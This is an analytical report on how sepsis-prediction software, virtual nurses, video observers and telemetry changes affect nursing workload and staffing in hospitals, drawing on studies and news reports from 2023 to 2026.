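In this example, screening cuts the ward's work by three-quarters but raises total hours by a quarter. The remote nurse's hours may also be harder to fill. UCHealth recruits experienced intensive care nurses for the centre, and Goldberg and colleagues report that recruiting and keeping staff there is still difficult.

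Some of the work also moves to the rapid-response teams. Around 2023, UCHealth let remote nurses call these teams directly, without first consulting the ward, when warning signs recurred within an hour. Call-outs rose by 25%, while transfers to intensive care and other higher levels of care fell by 8% (UCHealth, 2024). Ward nurses also check blood pressure more often after treating a flagged patient. About 150 technicians across the hospitals help place the cameras.

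### Trials and rollouts reported in 2025 and 2026

CONCERN, developed at Columbia University, uses machine learning to analyse how nurses keep their records. A worried nurse may take vital signs more often than the schedule requires, check a patient in the middle of the night or give more of the medicines prescribed as needed. The software turns these patterns into an hourly risk score. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, explains in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* that the score appears in the patient's chart, where clinicians can click for details, and does not interrupt them with an alert.

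A year-long trial of about 60,000 admissions randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. In units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in units with CONCERN also had an average stay more than half a day shorter and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, but were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

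The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, intensive care transfers and readmissions as outcomes, but not staff time. The score probably adds little work, because it uses records that nurses already keep. It may be less reliable on busy shifts, when nurses enter their readings late. It might also work less well on a ward where sensors have replaced most manual rounds, because the model relies partly on the extra checks that worried nurses make.

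Other recent studies also report patient outcomes rather than staff hours. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey introduced Epic's deterioration model at 11 hospitals and sent its alerts straight to rapid-response teams. In a before-and-after comparison, mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*.

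Hospitals in a Korean study adopted software that predicts cardiac arrest, each starting at a different time. Among patients with sepsis, 6.66% died with the software and 9.82% without it, according to *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Patients flagged by the software received stronger antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance. As at Kaiser, deaths fell without clear evidence that staff had acted differently.

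At Lausanne University Hospital, software sorts patients' records into confirmed, possible and ruled-out sepsis every six hours and shows each ward how well it is treating sepsis. Deaths among patients flagged as septic fell on the wards using the software but not on the control wards, according to *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*.

Randomised trials in emergency departments have measured how soon patients were treated. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a Thai trial in which a machine-learning alert cut the typical time from triage to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46. In an American trial of 598 patients, a warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Neither result shows how long nurses,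 doctors or pharmacists spent on the alerts.

### Whether earlier treatment repays the work

Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, a US nursing organisation, worries that companies develop tools without nurses and that hospitals then give them to nurses even if they solve no real problem. Such tools may make the job more burdensome, he says in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026). He recommends involving working triage nurses in the design, and Hagland notes that they can explain what happens when an alert arrives in the middle of assessing a patient. But Goettl is enthusiastic about sepsis warnings, because software can notice a pulse rising slowly over six hours and connect it with an old illness that the patient forgot to mention.

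Remote nurses describe the work more favourably. In *Surviving Sepsis With Tele-ICU Surveillance*, published by the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, a remote team reports screening hundreds of patients a week without involving bedside staff. But when a patient screened positive, the team ordered a blood test and contacted the ward, where someone had to take the sample.

Supporters of these systems reply that early treatment prevents more work later. A patient who gets antibiotics in time may avoid days of intensive care. Amy Hassell, chief nursing officer of UCHealth's remote centre, told The Colorado Sun that each hour of delay raises the risk of death by 10%, while *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* gives 4%. Neither figure measures staff workload, and a patient who survives may need more care than one who dies.

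Intensive care admissions fell at Kaiser but rose in the CONCERN trial. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which pooled earlier studies of alerts, found fewer deaths and shorter stays but no clear change in intensive care admissions.

CONCERN gives the best support for the claim that early treatment saves work. On a ward with one nurse for every five patients, half a day less in hospital saves 2.4 nursing hours per patient, or 240 hours per 100 patients. At Kaiser, 4.5% of ward patients went to intensive care. If CONCERN's hospitals had a similar rate, a 25% rise in transfers would mean about one extra transfer per 100 patients. Three days in intensive care, with one nurse for every two patients, would take about 40 nursing hours. The hours saved would still be much greater than the hours added, even though the last half-day of a stay is usually the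 lightest for nurses.

Kaiser's results are less encouraging, because it is unclear whether the total time patients spent in hospital fell. Once the system was live, patients who triggered an alert left hospital at a rate about 7% higher than before, but those who did not left at a rate about 2% lower. The faster discharges saved roughly half a day per alerted patient. Because patients without an alert outnumbered those with one by more than 11 to 1, their slower discharges added up to roughly 0.7 days for each alerted patient. The slower discharges may have had nothing to do with the alerts.

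Even if hospital stays do get shorter, nurses may not have less work. A hospital with patients waiting in its emergency department will quickly fill an empty bed, and a new patient's first day usually takes more nursing than the previous patient's last day.

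## Virtual nurses in American hospitals

A virtual nurse spends more of her shift talking to patients than UCHealth's remote sepsis nurses do, as they mostly read charts and telephone the ward. She appears on a television or tablet in the patient's room, from a command centre or her own home, and does parts of the ward nurse's job that don't require touching anyone. Virtual nurses are human, though the name can suggest a chatbot. Providence's *Co-Caring and Virtual Nursing*, a web page from a hospital group based in Washington state, assures patients that the nurses are "real people".

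### Who does what on a shift

*Virtual nursing implementation and 30-day patient readmissions* (Khairat, Zhou et al., 2026) describes how virtual nurses help discharge patients at nine hospitals in the south-eastern United States. The ward nurse asks an alert patient whether he would like to go through his discharge by video. If he agrees, she sets up a tablet and messages the virtual nurse through the electronic record. The virtual nurse goes through his instructions, medicines and follow-up care, asks him to explain the plan back to check that he has understood it, and messages the ward nurse when they have finished. The service runs from 7am to 7pm every day.

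Programmes differ, but they tend to divide the work like this:

| Work | Virtual nurse | Ward staff |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Medical history, list of home medicines, entries in the record | Skin checks, physical examination, drips |
| Teaching | Illness, medicines, follow-up | Injections, catheter bags |
| Discharge | Going through the instructions | Handing over papers, getting the patient to his transport |
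| Watching for decline | Reading the record, looking in by video | Measuring vital signs, treating the patient |
| Helping new nurses | Answering questions, giving advice | Supervising hands-on care |

Some virtual nurses do only part of this. CommonSpirit's *Virtual Integrated Care*, a recruitment page for a Chicago-based hospital group, describes two types. One works at a command centre and handles admissions, discharges and transfers. The other belongs to a ward's team, joins the doctors' rounds and answers when a patient presses a button.

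There is no standard number of patients per virtual nurse. Software lets one UCHealth nurse watch 1,000 patients for signs of sepsis, but a nurse who admits patients by video can talk to only one at a time. Nursing leaders at the hospital groups Providence and Trinity Health consider nurse-to-patient ratios outdated for this kind of work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Virtual nursing could upend traditional staff ratios*. Counts of completed tasks give a rough idea of the workload. At a Yale New Haven hospital, two virtual nurses handled 898 discharges and 466 admissions in six months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Virtual nursing results at 8 systems*. If both worked full time, each did about 26 a week, or one every hour and a half.

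Software is used mainly to watch for signs that patients are getting worse. Ardent Health, a hospital company in Tennessee, has virtual nurses and also uses automated monitoring of breathing, pulse and temperature. It credits the monitoring with spotting deteriorating patients up to 16 hours sooner, according to the American Organization for Nursing Leadership's *Virtual nursing decreases Ardent Health's turnover*. CommonSpirit is working with Creighton University on an AI prototype to help prevent falls and pressure injuries, according to the university's *Creighton Nursing & CommonSpirit to Pilot AI Prototype to Enhance Patient Care*. The studies below concern nurses working by video, not software.

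### Two studies from the University of North Carolina

*Bridging the Nursing Gap* (Liu, Xu and Staats, 2025) used data from 28,000 stays to compare changes over time at two East Coast hospitals, one of which had adopted virtual nursing. Virtual nursing shortened the average stay by more than 7% and cut readmissions by about 2%, according to *Solving a shortage with virtual nurses*, an article from UNC's Kenan-Flagler Business School. Virtual nurses helped more at admission than at discharge.

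The gains depended on how busy the ward was. On wards that were 50% to 75% full on the day a patient arrived, stays were 11.8% shorter and readmissions within 30 days fell by 4.7%. Emptier and fuller wards had no significant gains. Hospitals short of nurses would most want help on their fullest wards, where the problem may be too few staff for bedside care rather than too little time for paperwork. Stays also shortened when the virtual nurse had more years in the job than the bedside nurse, but not when the virtual nurse had fewer.

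A 7% shorter stay could offset the virtual nurse's time. On a five-day stay, 7% is about eight hours. With one ward nurse for every five patients, that saves 1.7 nursing hours, while the virtual nurse would spend two if admission and discharge took an hour each. The ward nurse also saves time on paperwork, so total nursing hours per patient might fall slightly. But the hospital will probably fill the bed with another patient. Only one hospital adopted virtual nursing, so anything else that changed there in the same period could also have shortened stays.

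The study by Khairat and colleagues covers more hospitals but looks only at discharges. They matched 4,662 virtual discharges with 4,662 in-person ones by patients' age, illness, risk of readmission and other characteristics. Within 30 days, 3.7% of the virtual group had returned to an emergency department, compared with 13.3% of the in-person group.

A single video conversation seems unlikely to prevent almost three-quarters of return visits. The ward nurse chose which patients to offer it to and may have left out those who were confused, upset or without family to help. When the researchers counted only each patient's first discharge, the rates were 4.7% and 7.3%. Most of the original gap therefore came from patients who were admitted repeatedly. Virtual discharge may have helped these patients most, or nurses may seldom have offered it to them.

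A separate analysis covered all patients at the nine hospitals, which introduced the service on seven different dates, and found that returns fell by 1.5 percentage points. If each virtual discharge cut the risk by 2.6 points, as the first-discharge comparison suggests, more than half of patients would have needed one to produce that fall, but the researchers describe uptake as fairly low. With the larger effect of 9.6 points, about one in six would have been enough. Either the larger estimate is more accurate than it seems, or something else was also reducing returns.

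The study did not record how long discharges took, so it can't show whether nurses' total hours rose or fell. It also can't separate the effect of video from the effect of having a nurse who handles only discharges, so a dedicated discharge nurse on the ward might do just as well.

Other controlled comparisons of virtual nursing have found smaller effects or none. *Evaluation of safety and care outcomes* (Savitz, Frederick and colleagues, 2023) compared Mayo Clinic wards in Minnesota, where experienced virtual nurses supported the ward team, with similar wards in Arizona. Deaths, intensive care transfers and length of stay did not differ significantly.

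### What bedside nurses think of them

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed registered nurses in ten states and asked those on general wards whether they worked with virtual nurses. *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients* (Muir, Maye and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 880 nurses who did, at 418 hospitals.

| Effect of virtual nurses | On the nurse's workload | On quality of care |
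|---|---|---|
| Much better | 8% | 11% |
| A little better | 35% | 42% |
| No change | 47% | 42% |
| Worse | 10% | 4% |

In all, 43% had less work and 53% saw better care. Reports such as HealthDay (2025) state that workload did not fall for 57% and rose for 10%, but the 57% includes the 10%.

The survey measured nurses' perceived workload, not hours, and it ran between December 2023 and March 2024, when some programmes were new. It also probably covers two different jobs, watching patients by camera and nursing tasks such as admissions. The most common task that nurses reported was observing patients (53%), ahead of admissions and discharges (45%) and teaching (37%). Several written comments describe someone watching confused patients by camera to stop them falling, a job that hospitals often give to technicians instead of nurses. Bedside nurses complained that these watchers phoned them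 repeatedly and could not step in themselves. The complaints about added work may therefore reflect camera watching more than virtual admissions, which many nurses praised.

Some nurses were unhappy with virtual admissions and discharges too. They had to correct errors in the record, repeat what the virtual nurse had taught, or pass messages back and forth. One thought she got to know her patients less well when somebody else did the admission. In *Virtual Nursing and the Future of Workforce Sustainability*, a commentary on the survey, Khairat and Clipper (2025) point out that the survey had no questions about whether virtual nurses could write directly in the hospital's record or worked for an outside company. Either factor could determine whether virtual nurses save work or create it.

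### A ward in New York and the Providence hospitals

Mount Sinai Hospital in New York hired virtual nurses for a 35-bed surgical ward through a company, Banyan Medical Solutions. *Virtual Nursing Pilot in the Inpatient Setting* (Gorbenko, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people, including seven bedside nurses and three virtual nurses. The bedside nurses were wary at first but came to like the service. They felt they worked less overtime and no longer had to leave an admission interview to answer other patients' calls. They also became more willing to accept a new patient near the end of a shift.

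The interviews also show that much of the work stayed on the ward. Virtual nurses couldn't message doctors or print discharge papers on the ward. A virtual nurse who couldn't answer a patient's question messaged the bedside nurse, who asked the doctor and sent back the reply. One patient nearly went home without learning how to inject his blood thinner, until his wife asked about it. After that, the bedside nurse read each patient's discharge summary before handing over. Bedside nurses often handled admissions for patients who needed an interpreter, because these could take more than an hour by video instead of the usual half hour.

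By these accounts, the service shifted work more than it removed it. Bedside nurses recalled discharges taking up to an hour. One virtual nurse also took about an hour, or an hour and a half with a newly diagnosed patient. She may have taught patients more thoroughly because nobody interrupted her. Nobody measured overtime or hours. Some of the research team worked in the hospital's innovation office, which helped to pay for the study. The company's nurses were also fairly junior, which may have limited the benefit to patients, judging by the North Carolina results.

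Providence changed the whole care team rather than adding help with paperwork. Under its Co-Caring model, a bedside nurse, a virtual nurse and a nursing assistant share the care of a group of patients, whereas one nurse used to do most of the work for four or five. *Early implementation study of a co-caring and virtual nursing model* (2025) compares changes between August 2023 and August 2024 on wards that did and did not adopt the model. Stays became slightly longer on the Co-Caring wards, while infections, readmissions and patients' ratings did not change significantly. Virtual nurses liked the model, but bedside nurses reported more difficulties with it.

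Providence's *Using real-world data to inform next-generation nursing* (2026) reports more discouraging results from a related study at its hospital in Anchorage, Alaska. The hospital introduced part of the model and added staff, but bedside nurses gave lower ratings for staffing, job satisfaction and whether they could finish their work, at least during the change. The researchers recommend clearer roles and more consultation with nurses.

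These results conflict with Providence's publicity. Its page for patients says Co-Caring cut discharge time by 20% and hospital infections by 5%. Becker's Hospital Review reports that stays on Co-Caring wards fell by 4.9%, or 22 to 35 minutes per discharge. The percentage and the minutes can't both describe length of stay, because 4.9% of a five-day stay is almost six hours. The minutes may refer to the discharge process. The controlled study is stronger evidence because it compares Co-Caring wards with others over the same period.

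### CommonSpirit's figures on turnover and infections

CommonSpirit makes the strongest claims for virtual nursing, but they vary between reports. Some concern infections that enter through urinary catheters and central lines, which are tubes into large veins. The first figures come from an interview with Julie Tuel, who runs the programme, in Becker's Hospital Review's *CommonSpirit cuts 1st-year RN turnover 41%*. Others appear in a company statement reprinted in Hospitals Magazine's *CommonSpirit Health's Culture of Innovation Nationally Recognized*, and in a July interview by Southwick (2026) in *CommonSpirit Health*.

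| Report | Nurses leaving in their first year | Infections | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker's Hospital Review | Down 41–47% | Down 21% | Apparently each site with its own past |
| Hospitals Magazine | Down 43%, voluntary departures only | Down 37% | Not stated |
| Southwick | Down more than 40% | Down, no figure | Not stated |

The turnover figures are close enough to reflect the same trend, although one excludes nurses who were dismissed. The infection figures are harder to reconcile. They may cover different sites or months, and infections on a single ward are rare enough that a few cases can change the percentage substantially.

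None of the three reports compares wards with and without virtual nurses, which matters because CommonSpirit was also doing other things to keep new nurses. In 2023 it began a year-long residency with mentors, coaching and classes, which had reached 81 of its hospitals by September 2025. Catholic Health World's *CommonSpirit hospitals see greatly improved nurse retention rate after implementing residency program* (2025) gives a retention rate of about 86% for new nurses who complete the residency, up from about 60% before. That would mean the share leaving fell from about 40% to 14%, a 65% drop, which is larger than the whole fall in turnover that CommonSpirit associates with virtual nursing. The 86% figure is flawed because it leaves out nurses who quit during the residency. CommonSpirit has also published a 91% retention rate for the residency, against a national average of 67%.

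The drop in infections may also have another cause, because CommonSpirit lists catheter infections among the targets of a separate improvement effort across the group. Tuel's July statement that virtual nursing is "contributing" to lower turnover and fewer infections is easier to defend than the headlines. CommonSpirit could use its own records to test the effect on turnover, because virtual nurses covered only 1,075 of its beds in spring 2026. It could compare how often new nurses left those wards with how often they left similar wards that had the residency but no virtual nurse.

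### Extra nurses or replacements

Hospitals deny that virtual nurses replace anyone. When a CommonSpirit hospital in Nebraska started its programme in June 2026, its head of nursing said it was "absolutely not intended to replace" bedside nurses, according to CHI Health (2026). Providence describes the virtual nurse as an additional caregiver. But in the Pennsylvania survey, one bedside nurse wrote of virtual nurses that managers were "trying to count them in the floor staffing ratio", and others thought the money should have paid for another nurse on the ward.

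On a hypothetical ward, six bedside nurses care for 30 patients, and each works a 12-hour shift, for a total of 72 hours. If the hospital adds a virtual nurse for the shift, it pays for 84 hours and each bedside nurse still has five patients. If the virtual nurse replaces a bedside nurse, the total stays at 72 hours, but each remaining bedside nurse has six patients. If the virtual nurse covers two such wards and each gives up a bedside nurse, the total falls to 66 hours per ward. A hospital that counted the virtual nurse in its ratio would still report five patients per nurse in the second case, although each bedside nurse would have six.

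The second arrangement leaves bedside nurses no worse off only if the virtual nurse takes 12 hours of work off them in a shift. That means 12 admissions and discharges at an hour each. The Mount Sinai ward had 14 to 20 in 24 hours, so it might come close on a busy day shift. A quieter ward would not, and turning or washing patients would still take as long as before.

Some hospitals do seem to expect to save on staff. The programme described in *The Virtual Nurse Program in a Community Hospital Setting* aimed, among other things, to lower salary costs. Guthrie Clinic, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and New York, cut its travelling nurses, who work on costly short contracts, from 172 full-time equivalents to 98 in the first year of its virtual care centre. It saved $7 million in labour costs, according to the American Hospital Association's *Guthrie Clinic Adds Virtual Care Hub to Address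 Nursing Shortage*. Staff turnover also fell, from 25% to 13%, so permanent nurses may have filled many of those 74 posts. Whether Guthrie used fewer nursing hours overall depends on how many nurses it hired for the wards and the centre.

Khairat and Clipper note that US policy has not settled whether virtual nurses count towards required staffing ratios. A review of virtual nursing studies published in *Nursing Outlook* in May 2026 calls for standard staffing measures and common data that every programme would report, according to AONL's *Standardized metrics needed for virtual nursing, study concludes*. To be useful, the data would need to show paid hours per patient separately for bedside nurses, virtual nurses and assistants, including contractors' staff. The reviewers also think that results vary because hospitals differ in leadership and readiness, not because virtual nursing is ineffective.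 That may be right, but it would be hard to establish without standard measures.

### Keeping nurses or adding them at the bedside

Hospitals' best argument for virtual nursing is that it keeps nurses from leaving. At Providence's first pilot ward, in Lubbock, Texas, turnover of first-year registered nurses fell by 73%, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Providence to expand co-caring model that adds virtual nurses to the team*. An executive put the return at about $450,000 on 30 beds, counting retention, shorter stays and fewer travelling nurses. Providence uses an estimate that replacing one bedside nurse costs $61,110, so retention alone would account for that return only if about seven fewer nurses left each year.

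The Lubbock figures are weak evidence. A single ward has few first-year nurses, so a few departures can change the percentage a lot, and a fall from 11 to three would be 73%. The pilot began in 2021, when the pandemic had exhausted the staff, so turnover might have fallen anyway. A Providence executive acknowledged that it is hard to attribute the gains to virtual nursing, according to *New care model lowers length of stay, boosts retention at Providence* in Becker's Hospital Review.

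The Pennsylvania researchers think the money should go to bedside staff. In a university news release quoted by HealthDay, Muir said there is no evidence that virtual nurses can safely substitute for nurses on the ward, and her colleague Karen Lasater said there is strong evidence linking more bedside nurses to better results for patients and staff. In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, Muir warned against treating a complex job as a list of separate tasks that others can take over. She and her colleagues produced much of the research on bedside staffing, and most of it compares hospitals rather than assigning staff at random. But it covers two decades and many hospitals, while the evidence that virtual nurses improve retention comes mostly from hospitals' own before-and-after figures.

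More bedside nurses would probably also help retention. Former hospital nurses most often named adequate staffing as the factor that might bring them back, whereas only 43% of nurses who work with virtual nurses feel any relief. An extra bedside nurse therefore looks like the better use of the money if a hospital can recruit one.

The argument for virtual nurses is stronger where a hospital cannot recruit, or where the virtual post attracts someone who would not work on a ward. Retired nurses and nurses with physical limitations can do the job, and they often have the experience that seemed to matter in the North Carolina study. A young nurse who leaves a ward for a virtual post does not add to the supply of nurses. None of the studies above compared a virtual nurse with a bedside nurse hired for the same money.

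## Technicians who watch patients on screens

Two kinds of hospital technician watch patients on screens. Video observers look out for patients who are about to climb out of bed and may fall. Telemetry technicians follow heart rhythms sent to a central display from electrodes on patients' chests. Unlike virtual nurses, neither needs a nursing licence. Both spend much of their shift watching, which makes whole posts easier to cut.

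### From bedside sitters to video observers

Hospitals often put a sitter, usually a nursing assistant, beside a patient who is confused and likely to fall. American hospitals have a strong financial reason to prevent falls, because in 2008 Medicare stopped reimbursing them for the resulting costs. But sitters are expensive, and hospitals short of staff struggle to find them.

With video monitoring, a technician elsewhere in the hospital watches several patients through cameras with two-way speakers, much as the virtual sitters in El Paso do. If a patient ignores a spoken request to wait for help, the technician calls the nurse or sets off an emergency alarm. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of video monitoring in hospitals and care homes, and most of the hospital studies concerned human watchers rather than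 AI.

Technicians in these studies each watched between 6 and 15 patients, so a patient who would otherwise have had a sitter needed between 1.6 and 4 paid hours of watching a day instead of 24. Some hospitals hired technicians and others moved sitters into the new posts, but no study reported a net increase in staff. At UConn John Dempsey Hospital in Connecticut, nursing assistants with bedside training each watch several patients through robots, according to the American Hospital Association's *Technology-enabled Care* (2026). The hospital began using the robots because the cost of sitters was rising.

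Nurses still have to answer the technicians' calls. In two of the studies reviewed, technicians called nurses 7 to 11 times a shift, though it is unclear whether that means for each patient or for everyone on the screen. Suppose one technician watches ten patients for 12 hours, replacing ten sitters who would have worked 120 hours in total. If each call takes a nurse five minutes, nine calls per patient would take nurses 7.5 hours, for a total of 19.5 staff hours. Nine calls for the whole group would take 45 minutes, for a total of 12.75 hours.

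The saving shrinks quickly if most of the ten patients would not have had a sitter. If only two would have had one, the hospital replaces 24 hours of work with 12.75 to 19.5. If only one would have, total hours rise. Some hospitals seem to use cameras for more patients than they used to give sitters, since a few of the studies describe waiting lists for the equipment. That may be good for the extra patients, but it stretches staff or adds work rather than replacing sitters.

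A small programme may also need more staff than its number of patients suggests. Five Canadian hospitals used video monitoring for 1,953 patients over two years. If each patient was on camera for about three days, as in the American studies, an average of eight were monitored at a time. One technician could watch them all, but staffing that position day and night takes between four and five full-time posts.

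### Falls and the patients left out

Stephen and colleagues cite an earlier systematic review of sitters, which included eight studies of video monitoring. In those studies, hospitals used fewer sitters without an increase in falls, and in some cases falls decreased. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and the earlier reviewers thought hospitals with poor results were less likely to publish them.

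The choice of patients also makes the cameras look more effective than they are, because the hardest patients often kept their sitters. A technician's voice helps only if the patient can hear, understand and obey it, so hospitals often excluded people who could not. Some gave a patient a sitter again if he repeatedly needed more than three spoken reminders or alarms within half an hour. A hospital where most patients at risk of falling have severe dementia could therefore replace far fewer sitters than the published studies suggest. A fair test would compare falls among all high-risk patients, including those whom the cameras could not help.

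Outside the United States, hospitals less often use paid sitters as a standard precaution. Stephen and colleagues point out that an American hospital can justify cameras if falls stay the same and sitter costs drop. Elsewhere, cameras are usually an extra expense and must reduce falls to be worthwhile. Technician-based monitoring has barely spread beyond the United States, and the reviewers are unsure why.

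### Constant calls and overloaded watchers

Nurses generally thought video monitoring prevented falls, but many American nurses still preferred sitters, who can catch a patient's arm. Nurses in one study complained of "hypervigilant" technicians who sounded alerts too often. In another, 40% of 55 nurses were dissatisfied with how technicians alerted them when patients needed help, though the survey did not establish whether the technicians called too often or too rarely. One hospital retrained its technicians to speak to patients more often before calling a nurse.

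Watching patients on screens shifts some work from sitters to nurses. Sitters used to deal with most attempts by patients to get up, and nurses now deal with the attempts that a technician can't stop by speaking to the patient. Bedside nurses in the Pennsylvania survey of virtual nursing made much the same complaint about people watching by camera.

The technicians can be overloaded too. On one brain injury unit, they stepped in 95 times a shift, or about once every five to eight minutes, depending on the length of the shift. While a technician talks to one patient, nobody may be watching the others. Some technicians felt unprepared to talk to nurses, did not know the medical terms or were uncomfortable watching certain patients. In a survey of 106 nurses, just over half had received no training on video monitoring.

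A hospital can reduce the calls by giving each technician fewer patients. It can also send the sickest or most restless patients back to sitters. Both measures make the scheme safer but reduce the savings, which may explain why some nurses felt that managers were pressing them to choose the camera while leaving them responsible if the patient fell.

### Cameras with no one watching

Newer systems use software to detect when a patient is leaving a bed or chair and send an alert to a nurse's phone or a screen at the nurses' station. Some show the patient as a stick figure or blurred outline to protect privacy. About a fifth of the studies reviewed by Stephen and colleagues tested such systems, all in small pilots. None shows how these systems would affect staffing across a large hospital.

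These systems could make the technician unnecessary, but nurses would then have to judge every alert themselves. Hospitals have long used similar alarms, triggered by pressure pads in beds and chairs when a patient gets up. Pooled studies and a later randomised trial found that heavy use of these alarms did not reduce falls. Unlike the pads, camera software lets a nurse look at the image before deciding whether to run.

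Oxevision, a British system used mainly on psychiatric wards, applies the same idea to patients who may harm themselves. A camera in the bedroom feeds software that estimates pulse and breathing rate, so staff can check a sleeping patient without opening the door. The software can also alert staff to activity such as a patient spending a long time in the bathroom. Wells and Park made Oxevision one of their three case studies of AI in nursing, alongside a scheduling tool and Epic's charting software. They argue that hospitals are introducing such tools haphazardly, with significant risks for patients and workers.

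The camera's effect on staff would depend on how often its reading replaces a visit. On a ward of 16 patients, hourly checks over an eight-hour night, at two minutes each, would take staff about 4.3 hours. If a camera check takes half a minute and works three times out of four, and staff visit the patient each time it fails, the total would fall to about 2.1 hours. Staff could spend the two hours saved talking to patients who are awake. The ward probably could not cut a post, because a psychiatric ward needs enough people on duty at night to handle an emergency.

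*How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?*, a review, describes interviews with 28 psychiatric nurses, who thought AI systems reduced routine work and left more time for therapeutic relationships but could not replace empathy or judgement. Their opinions were about AI in general, and the interviews did not measure the effects of a camera system.

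Cameras may also disturb the patients they are supposed to protect. One video observer scheme excluded people who already heard voices, presumably because a technician speaking through a loudspeaker could make this worse. Stephen and colleagues found that hospitals that asked patients for consent often got low rates of agreement, while those that used cameras by default unless patients objected had few refusals. This suggests that many patients put up with a camera they would not have chosen.

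### When the system also watches staff

Cameras aimed at patients' beds also film the staff who come to them. One AI system in the falls studies detected when staff entered the room and reminded them on their handheld devices how long it had been since the last visit. Hospital leaders valued such systems for checking whether staff followed procedures, while some staff felt watched or judged. Doctors in one study thought the cameras intruded on them more than on patients.

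In a 2026 survey, 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported that their behaviour was tracked (Diaz, 2026, *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*). The figure is hard to interpret because it depends on what nurses count as tracking. Electronic records log almost everything a user does, so in one sense hospitals already track nearly all their nurses. The 65% may therefore reflect how many notice it.

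How managers use the data matters more for workload. In KVIA's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), seven current and former Kaiser Permanente nurses who give advice by phone said that managers routinely criticised nurses for calls longer than 15 minutes or summoned them to discuss their performance. A time limit like this can make a service look more productive, but a patient whose problem needs 20 minutes may have to call again. AI systems that check whether staff wash their hands can also collect video, location data or data from wearable devices about individuals. European data protection law may apply where staff are identifiable, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings*.

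National Nurses United (2023) connects this surveillance with job cuts. In comments to the US government, the union argued that employers use automated monitoring to move patients into cheaper forms of care, and that they wrongly assume technology can replace health professionals at the bedside. The evidence on video observers partly supports this, since many American hospitals adopted cameras to spend less on sitters. But a hospital can also track its nurses without cutting any jobs, and the survey does not show how often hospitals do both.

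### Telemetry technicians

Patients with a heart problem, or at risk of one, often wear electrodes connected to a small transmitter. The monitoring system sounds an alarm when the heart rhythm seems dangerous, but many alarms are false. A telemetry technician looks at the tracing, decides whether it needs attention and contacts the nurse if it does.

Some hospitals display heart tracings at the nurses' station, while others send them to a central unit, sometimes far away, where technicians watch them. Saint Joseph Hospital, part of CommonSpirit, has sent its tracings to technicians in Phoenix, Arizona, since April 2023. The American Hospital Association favours central units. It says the technicians add a layer of observation, can spare ward staff the work of watching monitors and may reduce alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because they hear so many.

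One person can follow only so many tracings. Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, asked 42 technicians and nurses to watch simulated screens with 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients. Participants with more patients took longer to report a simulated cardiac arrest, and those with 48 were more likely than any other group to miss the 20-second target. The laboratory session lasted four hours, and a technician on a 12-hour night shift might do worse. Even so, a telemetry technician can cover several times as many patients as a video observer, who also has to talk to them.

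Cleveland Clinic gave its nurses direct electronic access to patients' heart tracings but kept its central technicians. According to Cleveland Clinic's *technology is improving accessibility to patient vitals*, nurses can interpret the tracings of their four or five patients in about ten minutes and no longer have to wait for a shared printer. This saves nurses time without making them responsible for every alarm.

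### Springfield, Ohio

In November 2026 Mercy Health–Springfield Regional Medical Center said it would phase out its telemetry technicians. The change will eliminate "dozens" of posts, according to *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on reporting by the Springfield News-Sun. If each screen needs four to five full-time technicians, two dozen would be enough for about five screens.

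Wilkins describes the replacement as AI, but the hospital's quoted statements do not mention AI. A spokesperson said the hospital was "upgrading patient monitoring technology" to bring critical information closer to the bedside, and that the new system would send patient data straight to caregivers in real time. Such a system need not use machine learning. Heart monitors have long used fixed rules to detect abnormal rhythms, and the hospital may simply be sending their alarms to different people. The statements suggest that bedside staff will receive the alarms, but do not specify whether the alarms will go to each nurse's phone or to a shared screen, or whether anyone will filter them first.

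The hospital argues that nurses can act sooner if the information reaches them directly. A technician who sees a dangerous rhythm has to find and phone the right nurse, who may not pick up. The union that represents the technicians, SEIU District 1199, was meeting hospital administrators to "determine next steps" for the people affected. Wilkins lists other risks, including more false alarms for nurses, dependence on a network that may fail, and staff trusting the software too much. One local resident wrote on Facebook that several nurses at the hospital expected more work.

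That expectation is reasonable. At Houston Methodist, central technicians dismissed about half the alerts from patients' chest patches before they reached a nurse. Suppose a technician in a hospital like Springfield's also dismisses half, and watches 40 patients who set off 400 alarms in a 12-hour shift. Without the technician, nurses would get 200 more alarms. At a minute each, these would take 3.3 hours of nursing time, while removing the technician would save 12 hours. Total staff hours would fall, but if each nurse had five patients, each would be interrupted 25 more times per shift. If the new system filtered out false alarms as well as the technician did, the nurses would have no extra work.

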